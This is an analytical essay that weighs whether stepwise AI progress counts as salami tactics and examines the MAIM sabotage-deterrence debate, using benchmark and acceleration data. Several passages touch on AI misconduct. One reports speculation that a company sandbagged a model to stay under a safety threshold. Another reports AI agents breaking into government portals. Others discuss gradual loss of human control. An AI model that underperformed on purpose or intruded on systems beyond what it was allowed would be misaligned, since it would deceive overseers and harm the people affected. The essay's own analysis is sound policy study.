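Enrichment and AI are both *dual use*, meaning the same work serves civilian and military ends. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. Training that makes an AI model better at finding and fixing software flaws can also make it better at attacking computers. A state can therefore defend most steps as ordinary economic activity, often truthfully.

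Uranium enrichment and AI development also both happen inside a country's own borders. Iran enriched uranium on its own territory, so other countries could not station soldiers in its way, as the Western allies did in Berlin. A rival that wanted to stop Iran had to attack a sovereign country first, over a capability it had not yet used. The same would be true of stopping a rival's AI laboratory. Intent is equally hard to establish in both cases, because a government may want a capability for commerce, as a bargaining chip or for domination, and may change its mind as it gets closer.

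AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Until June 2025, the agency's inspectors weighed Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent and published the total every three months, so Iran's rivals argued about what the stockpile meant but seldom about its size. States would have to watch each other's AI projects mostly by means other than international inspection.

AI also has no equivalent of the separative work unit. The nearest candidate is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. But nobody can say in advance exactly what abilities a given amount of effective compute will produce, whereas a given amount of separative work yields a known quantity of uranium at a known purity in any country.

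Finally, enrichment has a known endpoint, although 60 per cent uranium blurs it. The percentages in the last column of the enrichment table are shares of the 214 SWU in its bottom row. Nobody knows the equivalent total for AI, so a government watching a rival's models improve can't tell whether they have reached the equivalent of 5 per cent or 60 per cent enrichment.

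## Whether gradual AI progress counts as salami tactics

Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, but the closest equivalent for AI is a composite test score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or questions) into a single number. Epoch sets the scale by giving 130 to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

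### How large the steps are

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch recalculates old scores as results come in, so they shift by about a point between editions.

In Epoch's table, new models broke the record 17 times between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Fourteen of these gains were under 3 points, and the median was 2. GPT-5.5 Pro gained just over 3. The two largest gains came in September and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 each added more than 6 points. Both models were early *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and together they account for 35 per cent of the total rise. Since then the record has grown by about 14 points a year, so a typical gain of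 2 points represents about seven weeks of progress.

| Record model | Company | Released | Score | Gain | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 151.28–155.05 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 153.04–157.24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 153.70–159.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 156.10–161.24 |
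| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 158.95–164.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 159.33–165.76 |

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, offers a rule of thumb that five points on a similar index kept by Anthropic roughly double a model's chance of success at a task. The rule makes more sense for odds, since a 60 per cent chance can't double. If it also holds on Epoch's scale, a 2-point gain turns a 50 per cent chance of success into 57 per cent, which a user might not notice. The 40 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would multiply the odds by 256, so Astra would succeed half the time at a task that GPT-4 would complete once in 257 attempts.

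The lead also changes often. GPT-4 kept the record for almost a year, but no later model in the table has kept it for more than three and a half months. Between March 2023 and June 2026 the record moved between companies nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September 2026 Epoch had Astra 2 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis's competing index had the two tied (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead that index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

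### What the tests can tell apart

Each row's interval in the table overlaps the next row's. Across the whole series, only the two jumps of late 2024 produced records whose intervals don't overlap the previous record's. But the intervals for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which are four months and three records apart, do not overlap.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the same difficulty with its *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's table of January 2026, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes (with an interval of 74 to 201), GPT-5 had 214 (117 to 480) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 320 (170 to 729). A horizon of three hours lies inside all three intervals, so on those figures alone the three models might be equally good. Yet GPT-4's horizon was under four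 minutes, so horizons have clearly risen. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to a fifth but didn't change this pattern.

A test can still detect a single step. METR gives the models the same tasks, and much of the width of each interval comes from chance in which tasks it included. If those tasks were unusually easy for their length, they raised every model's result in the same way. Comparing the models task by task removes that source of error.

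Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and the older one solves 50 and the newer one 58. If the scores are treated as separate samples, their confidence intervals are about 40 to 60 and 48 to 68, and two equally good models would show a gap that large about one time in four. Suppose also that the newer model solved 48 of the 50 tasks that the older one solved, plus ten others. The two models then differed on only 12 tasks, and the newer one solved ten of them. Two equally good models would split those 12 tasks that unevenly less than 4 per cent of the time. Anyone who keeps the old results for each task can therefore detect a gain that is not apparent from the published intervals.

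A shortage of hard tasks is a worse problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic told METR that its latest model, Mythos 5.2, solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. It also scores near the maximum on another test, where earlier models scored between half and three quarters. Once a model solves almost every task, its successor can't score much higher, so even a substantial improvement would look small.

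High scores can also overstate what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index.

### Sudden gains

Some abilities have grown in large jumps rather than thin slices. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the start of September. Over the same period, the record on Epoch's index rose by only 7 or 8 points.

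An index averages many skills, so a large gain in one may barely change it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The score on a software engineering test rose from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent, while the score on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot rose from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent, although Anthropic had not trained the model on some of the robot skills.

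A sudden gain in a score can also come from steady improvement in the skills a task requires. If a task takes 20 actions in a row and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it finishes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per action, it finishes 67 per cent of the time. A test that counted only finished tasks would show the model going from useless to useful, even though its accuracy on single actions had risen modestly.

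The sudden gain is still real. Breaking into a computer network requires every step to work, so completed tasks are a better guide to danger than progress on individual steps. An evaluator might see a long run of small improvements on those steps and still face an abrupt change in what a model can do.

### Steps without a new model

People who count releases also miss steps, because capability can rise without any new model appearing.

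Developers can train an existing model further. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, R1, which it made by giving the same base model more training. Epoch scores V3 at 133.12 and R1 at 139.72, a gain as large as o1-mini's. Developers can also use more computing power for each answer, as OpenAI does with its "Pro" versions. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day as the standard GPT-5.5 and scores 3 points higher, a larger margin than most new records have over the previous one.

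Better tools can matter more than either. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 twice on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

Users can run many copies of a model together. Anthropic says an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and that the model directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop. Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as the public does (quoted by Mowshowitz in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors).

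The hardest steps to see are models that a company uses but doesn't release. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 with access to unpublished data. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) that the newest scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the company's best released model. Anthropic's index uses a different scale from Epoch's, so these scores aren't comparable with those above, but a gap of 4 points is twice the typical gain when a model sets a new record.

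Including those hidden models changes how the trend looks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in early 2026 and no change in the rate. Even with complete data, Anthropic at first misread its own acceleration, describing it as a one-time jump before switching to "a change of slope" in its documentation for Mythos 5.2.

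Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out weaknesses in the estimate. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that figure very uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

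### Rivals that can match each other

Maass's definition requires rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope and the prospect of repetition. Whether AI progress meets this definition depends on who is supposed to be taking from whom.

The United States and China are rivals in his sense because they compete over a long period and each cares about its position relative to the other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, and one company's gain is often another's loss. A developer and the public are not rivals. If a company's models slowly become dangerous, the public may lose a great deal, but the company doesn't profit from that loss, and its own staff share it.

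Even true rivals in AI have an option missing from Maass's game, in which the rival can only accept or retaliate. A state that sees its rival train a better model can also train a better one itself, and so can a company, as the changing lead on Epoch's index suggests. Spain, by contrast, had no comparable territory to annex in response when it lost Florida.

Matching changes the result. Suppose that each step shifts 2 units of influence from one side to the other, as in the ten-step example, and costs 1 to build. Suppose also that it adds to a danger both sides share, which costs each of them 0.5. In any round, a state ends up with the following:

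| | Rival holds still | Rival takes a step |
|---|---|---|
| State holds still | 0 | −2.5 |
| State takes a step | +0.5 | −2 |

Each side is 0.5 better off taking the step, whatever the other does, so both take it. The shifts of influence cancel, and each side loses 2 per round. After ten rounds each has lost 20, as much as the rival lost in the earlier example by letting every slice go.

The outcome depends on how seriously the two sides take the danger. If each step added more than 1 to the danger for both sides, neither would want to take it, even if the other did. Governments or companies that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether they are in a race.

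Maass assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. That assumption fits the danger that one state comes to dominate the others, but not the danger that people lose control of AI systems, which would hurt the state that caused it along with everyone else. The salami comparison therefore fits a fear of Chinese or American supremacy much better than a fear of losing control.

### A gain made at home

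Nobody asks a rival's permission to train a model, so every new model is a fait accompli in a loose sense. But in every case Maass studies, the change happens in a place where the rival has a claim or a position to lose, as in Florida and Crimea.

Some of the steps in *Salami Tactics* more closely resemble gradual AI progress. Maass lists Chinese construction in the South China Sea, Russian military flights over eastern Europe and Russian moves to control resources in the Arctic. He describes the aim as influence within a "competitive arena", which need not be territory. If the arena is military and economic power, a country gains influence when a model improves its cyber operations.

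This reading is too broad. A new shipyard, a good harvest or a well-funded university also makes a country stronger relative to its rivals, and nobody calls these salami tactics. Building a capability resembles taking something from a rival only if the capability reduces what the rival can do, for instance by letting a state break into networks the rival relies on or weaken the rival's nuclear deterrent. Some AI capabilities plausibly would do this, but most of the improvement on Epoch's index is not of that kind.

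The rival also suffers no definite loss on the day training finishes, and if the model is secret, the rival may not know it has a decision to make.

### Size, repetition and intent

The steps are clearly small enough for salami tactics, since most add about 2 points. But Maass's takers keep each step small because a large one would bring retaliation, and the small steps in AI have a simpler explanation. Companies release a model when they have one to sell, and they don't want to wait while a competitor releases its own. OpenAI took the record four times between December 2025 and April 2026, a pace that looks more like commercial haste than caution about anyone's reaction.

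Developers also can't choose the size of a step as exactly as a state can choose which fort to seize, because they learn much of what a model can do only after training it. The two big jumps of 2024 were three times the usual size, and no government visibly tried to stop OpenAI over either. If large steps pass unopposed as easily as small ones, the size of the small steps doesn't explain why no one opposes them.

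AI developers easily meet Maass's standard for repetition, which requires only the prospect of further steps. Every leading developer openly plans a next model, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI companies' openness about their aims is uncharacteristic of salami tactics, however. Maass advises anyone who wants to succeed with these tactics to present each step as legitimate and their ambitions as limited, so that those in the rival government who favour accepting the step have arguments for doing so. AI companies have announced that they intend to build systems more capable than people, and some of their leaders have warned that the result could be catastrophic.

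Training a model is always deliberate, so the open question about intent is whether anyone means to gain at a rival's expense in steps the rival will tolerate. Government programmes might have that intention. A company that hopes to earn more than its competitors means to gain at their expense, but not necessarily in steps they will tolerate.

### Whether a trained model can be undone

Irreversibility isn't part of Maass's definition, but a low chance of reversal (v) makes a rival readier to let a step pass.

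A model is a set of files, so a developer can withdraw it in an afternoon. If nobody else has the files, deleting them eliminates the model. The capability is much harder to remove, because the people who trained the model still know how, and their next attempt will probably be quicker. If the model helped write the software that trains its successor, the developer still has that software after deleting the model.

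New capabilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average. Once a comparable open-weight model is released, withdrawing the original makes little difference, because people around the world have copies that nobody can recall.

So v is high when a model has just finished training, at least for its owner, and falls towards zero within months. The method behind the model lasts longer, like an Iranian engineer's knowledge of centrifuges. This fits with Anthropic's reason for censoring METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

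### Salami tactics, drift or a race

A series of small steps towards a danger point can come about in three ways. One side may be using salami tactics, deliberately gaining on a rival a little at a time. The steps may add up through drift, without anyone deciding on the total. Or two sides may be racing openly, each aware of where the steps lead but unwilling to stop first. All three can produce the same graph of test scores, so telling them apart requires evidence of how the parties behave.

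| | Salami tactics | Drift | Open race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the steps are small | to stay below what a rival would resist | nobody chose the total | each side releases what it has |
| What each side tells others | its aims are limited | this model is only slightly better than the last | it intends to go much further |
| Reaction to proof of a large total rise | disputes or hides it | surprise | it already knew |
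| Reaction to a verified offer that everyone stop | refuses or cheats | no settled view | accepts, if it trusts the offer |

The best evidence for drift comes from Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, in which the company told investors that it had in the past failed to identify "a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after it has occurred". People outside the company were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also notes that Anthropic argues for the safety of each new model by listing what has changed since the last one. He accepts this as more or less unavoidable when releases come so often, but worries that the company will dismiss each marginal change and rely on old arguments for too long.

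There is some evidence of more calculated behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, judged it more likely too high than too low, and considered a factor above 2 plausible. The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attached consequences to it. Mowshowitz suspects that the company may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay under the limit, since an earlier version was better at AI research than the released one.

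He has no direct evidence for this, and safety training or cost could explain the difference. The day after the release, Anthropic also declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had invited METR in, which a company trying to hide a cumulative total would be unlikely to do, but it then censored most of what METR found.

Most of what the companies do looks like racing. They publish their ambitions, overtake each other every few months and guard their methods from each other. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, while METR was finding that his company had doubled its pace. In the table of payoffs above, a player who would rather everyone stopped but won't stop alone behaves this way. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, so an offer they could verify would test whether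 they meant it.

Racing and drift also occur together. Competition explains why each step happens, and the habit of comparing each model with the last explains why the cumulative change keeps surprising people whose job is to monitor it. Nothing published so far shows a government or company choosing the size of its steps to avoid provoking a rival. This is weaker evidence against deliberate salami tactics than it sounds, because military programmes and Chinese laboratories have not given outsiders the access that METR had at Anthropic.

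### For and against the term

The best argument for calling AI progress salami tactics is based on rivalry between states. Suppose one state is ahead and believes that a large enough lead would let it dominate. It keeps training slightly better models, knowing that no single one would justify an attack on its data centres. Each model is a deliberate act that shifts power a little and leaves the rival to accept it or escalate. On this view, training the models at home makes the tactic stronger, because the rival would have to strike first.

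One objection to calling gradual AI progress salami tactics is that the term implies a culprit and a victim, while most participants in the AI race are both. A rival can respond to a step with one of its own. Developers also take small steps for commercial reasons, and they say publicly where they are heading. The term also suggests deterrence as the remedy, since that is how governments answer salami tactics. But a threat is of little use against a developer that doesn't know how far it has gone, and a developer that is more afraid of falling behind may ignore it.

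The objections are convincing for the industry as a whole. "Salami tactics" would fit a state that paced its programme to stay below a rival's known limit, and evidence of that could still emerge. But the label has limited importance for the watching government, because in Maass's rule for accepting a step, the other side's motives matter only through x_R, the further losses the government expects. A rival that reaches a decisive lead without planning to imposes the same losses as one that planned it. In either case, the government has to weigh a small, uncertain loss from each new model against what it would lose by responding.

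## Small steps and the threat to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known proposal for how a government might respond to a rival's AI project is to threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

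### What MAIM proposes

The paper is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled it might be able to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines or stop their missiles, which would leave those rivals at its mercy. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would see a threat to their survival in both cases, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this situation, because the largest data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect, and they offer advice on keeping it stable.

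The threats escalate from espionage, such as reading the messages of a laboratory's staff, to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable anyway, so such sabotage is easy to hide. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and then missile strikes on them, which the paper calls probably unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. The earlier steps are *deterrence by denial*, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while the last is *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens retaliation.

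Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to bury or fortify them. They also want inspections, so that a state can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a chatbot.

Their main example of a dangerous project is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks later gave such a fleet of automated researchers as an example of a red line, and said that a recursion would probably take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

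### A speed-up with no clear beginning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a critique a month later. *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems with MAIM under all of them.

| Condition | Problem for MAIM |
|---|---|
| The target can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | small steps may never clearly cross it |
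| The deterring state can monitor the line | a foreign government can't easily see what a model can do |
| The deterring state can communicate the line clearly | the paper doesn't define it precisely |
| The deterring state has the means to carry out the threat | sabotage delays a project without ending it |
| It has the will to do so | open attacks risk escalation |
| The cost of the threat exceeds the gain from the act | a delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
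| The target weighs costs and benefits | fear or ambition may lead it to gamble |

The salami objection concerns the first condition. AI already helps people do AI research, and each new model helps a little more. MIRI expects this speed-up to increase smoothly, with no single model marking the start of a recursion, so a rival never has a clear justification for striking. A laboratory could go from AI that writes some of its code to AI that runs whole projects. If one person still signed off on each project, the laboratory could deny that its research was fully autonomous.

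Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information. But Anthropic's experience doesn't establish that the rise is smooth, because the company at first thought the change was a one-time jump.

A red line at the recursion itself would also leave little time to respond. MIRI borrows the nuclear term "breakout" for the distance between AI that writes software on its own, which everyone accepts, and an AI-built weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Iran's breakout time fell to days because it did most of the enrichment work in steps that its rivals tolerated. AI breakout time could shrink in the same way if ordinary commercial models gain most of the abilities needed for a recursion.

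Drawing the line earlier brings other problems. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so a limit on AI research ability would also restrict useful products. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after training it. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the chips and data centres that frontier AI requires.

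MIRI also argues that the original paper's reasoning is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, but the threat depends on a red line that the state can't monitor without inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things not clearly connected with dangerous AI until the rival allowed inspections, but MIRI regards this as a kind of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

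This problem may be less serious than it looks, because a state can act on partial evidence. Other countries imposed sanctions on Iran without full access to its nuclear sites, and in 2015 Iran accepted extra inspections in return for relief. Most of those sanctions had nothing to do with centrifuges. However, sanctions are much milder than sabotage, and China and the United States are harder to pressure than Iran was.

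The critique also gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would stop anyone. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both continued, but more slowly. MIRI admits that these exercises are a limited sample.

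### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines the difficulty of monitoring a rival's AI progress. Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little that a satellite can detect. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. A rival would have to watch many laboratories, some spread over several sites, and a breakthrough might happen too fast to be reported in time. Spying can also make things worse, because the methods used to track a rival's progress can also be used to steal its secrets. The side being watched can't tell which is happening, and it may spread false information to make its progress look slower.

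Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. He fears that each side, expecting the other to strike when it gets close, will try to strike earlier.

Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this problem because a missile launch is a distinct, visible event. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent, and they call this a "salami slicing problem". If American AI improves gradually, it is hard to say which improvement China should treat as equivalent to a launch. They add that governments regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and that a state may hesitate to carry out the sabotage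 it threatens. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, describes how the leading state might add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that its rival never sees a sudden change. Delaney put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that China would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, and then 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that MAIM can fail at several points even if each one is more likely than not to hold.

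### The reply to the critics

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply that much of the criticism of MAIM is really about the race to superintelligence. They argue that states will spy on each other, misjudge each other's progress and consider attacking whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that the proposal adds ways to limit the danger, such as an agreed escalation ladder and inspections.

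MAIM's defenders also say that it does have a red line, the intelligence recursion. Some critics fear a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but the defenders reply that most projections put it at months to years, which leaves time to disrupt it. If waiting for a recursion proves too late, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines with wider margins.

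Hendrycks and Khoja's most important argument is that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test it. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague to help, including a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Governments can start with an ambiguous line and clarify it in regular talks. If talks fail, a government can use its first small acts of sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far.

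Delaney gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know which aerial incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

Schelling made the same point about uncertain thresholds, and it is the best answer to the claim that salami tactics must defeat any vague line. But when an attack shuts down a power grid, everyone knows afterwards that it happened. With AI, a government may have to decide whether the triggering event has happened at all. Vague laws work partly because a court eventually rules on each case and later courts follow the ruling. Rival states have no such court, so when one lets a step pass, the other may treat that as a precedent.

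Secret sabotage is also a poor way to communicate a red line. The lower rungs of the escalation ladder look attractive because the victim may blame a failed training run on a software bug, but then the attack slows the rival without the rival learning where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters people whoever carries it out. That is plausible when the aim is to deny the rival a capability. To communicate a red line, though, a state has to let the rival know what it did and why, which gives up much of the safety of acting in secret.

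The reply also lowers the standard for success. Even if a rival carries on, sabotage could push it towards less risky methods, and protecting its projects would use up money and staff. A rival that fortified its laboratories and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the pressure will eventually persuade both sides to accept inspections. These effects could be worthwhile, but a rival that is slowed rather than stopped could still succeed through salami tactics.

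They say that MAIM, unlike MAD, works through pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is not an encouraging precedent, because the attacks came late, targeted a much weaker opponent, and left the inspectors unable to find the uranium.

### Gradual progress as a reason for restraint

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, agrees that progress will be gradual but reaches the opposite conclusion. MIRI took its conditions for deterrence partly from his earlier work, *Understanding Deterrence*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in early 2026, Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through "a thousand incremental steps", with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. He argues that even a brilliant AI would need years to turn its discoveries into tested drugs or finished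 weapons. He therefore sees no single moment at which one state could impose its will on all the others, and little reason for a preventive war.

The threat of sabotage would then create a danger that gradual progress alone would not. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also warned that both sides would watch for a critical moment that nobody could identify, and that this might produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

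Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI abroad, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. It would disperse and protect its own data centres, the kind of fortification that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas MAIM would make the threat of attack permanent.

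Fearon's model supports Mazarr's view that war is less likely when no single moment is decisive. If each step is small enough, a defender prefers waiting to fighting, but its losses can add up until it has nothing left. Mazarr's argument therefore also depends on his claim that no state will build a lasting lead. A rival that can match each step loses little, so he is right to make investment part of the plan.

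That claim is uncertain. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that a lead of a few months means little while progress is slow, but could become a large gap in ability if AI research sped up sharply. Mazarr concedes that things could change if a single, profound threshold appeared, and that leaders may act on a false belief in one. He thinks they don't hold such a belief now, and cites reports that Chinese experts see a long competition over how widely countries use AI.

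### Whether the argument covers loss of control

Mazarr says much less about losing control of AI. He lists it among the dangers, and he predicted that the first of a series of alarming incidents might come within months. Incidents followed. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a November 2026 report in the Brazilian magazine Veja, mentions OpenAI agents that broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and similar reports about other laboratories. Mazarr treats such events as separate accidents, serious but limited, that a well-prepared society can absorb.

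That works for accidents a society can recover from. It doesn't address drift, a gradual but still dangerous loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this in a part of their paper that has little to do with sabotage. Companies hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, armies do the same, and people forget how to do the work themselves. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", with no seizure of power at any point.

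Mazarr's remedies could even add to this danger. Keeping level with a rival protects a state from domination but adds to any risk the two sides share. Dispersing data centres and protecting them from attack would also make it harder to shut down an AI system that was out of control. Mazarr's programme includes work on making AI controllable, but he doesn't explain how a state would recognise that it was gradually losing control or when it should stop.

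MAIM does little to prevent this either. A threat to attack a recursion doesn't stop a country from handing over its economy one department at a time, and its rivals may be glad to see it weaken itself. If they feared that the whole world would suffer, they would have a reason to intervene, but it would still be unclear which step was one too many. Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote about this danger again in an essay of 22 November 2026, in which he appealed to AI researchers to change course. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

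### Sabotage and the acceptance rule

Maass's rule helps show what the two sides disagree about. Under the rule, a rival accepts a step if r > v(i + x_R), where v is the chance of reversing the step. Sabotage seldom reverses a step completely, so here v can stand for the share of the expected loss that sabotage prevents.

Suppose the current step would harm the rival by 2, and the whole series might end in a decisive loss of 1,000. The rival can respond with covert sabotage, which would harm the rival itself by 5 and prevent a tenth of the expected loss, or with missile strikes, which would harm it by 300 and prevent six tenths. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

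| Chance of the decisive loss | Expected loss (i + x_R) | Net gain from covert sabotage | Net gain from strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | −3.8 | −292.8 |
| 5% | 52 | 0.2 | −268.8 |
| 20% | 202 | 15.2 | −178.8 |
| 50% | 502 | 45.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 602 | 55.2 | 61.2 |

Covert sabotage becomes worthwhile for the rival once it puts the chance of a decisive loss at about 5 per cent, and strikes become the better choice only at about 59 per cent. Between these two estimates, the rival interferes without trying to end the project, which is roughly what MIRI saw in its exercises.

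The immediate loss of 2 hardly matters in this calculation. The result depends almost entirely on x_R, the losses still to come, which the rival has to estimate from poor evidence. This is Arnold's problem, and it explains why both sides of the argument can sound convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a government will come to see a rival's project as a threat to its own survival, while Mazarr expects governments to keep their estimates of x_R low because progress will be gradual and uneven.

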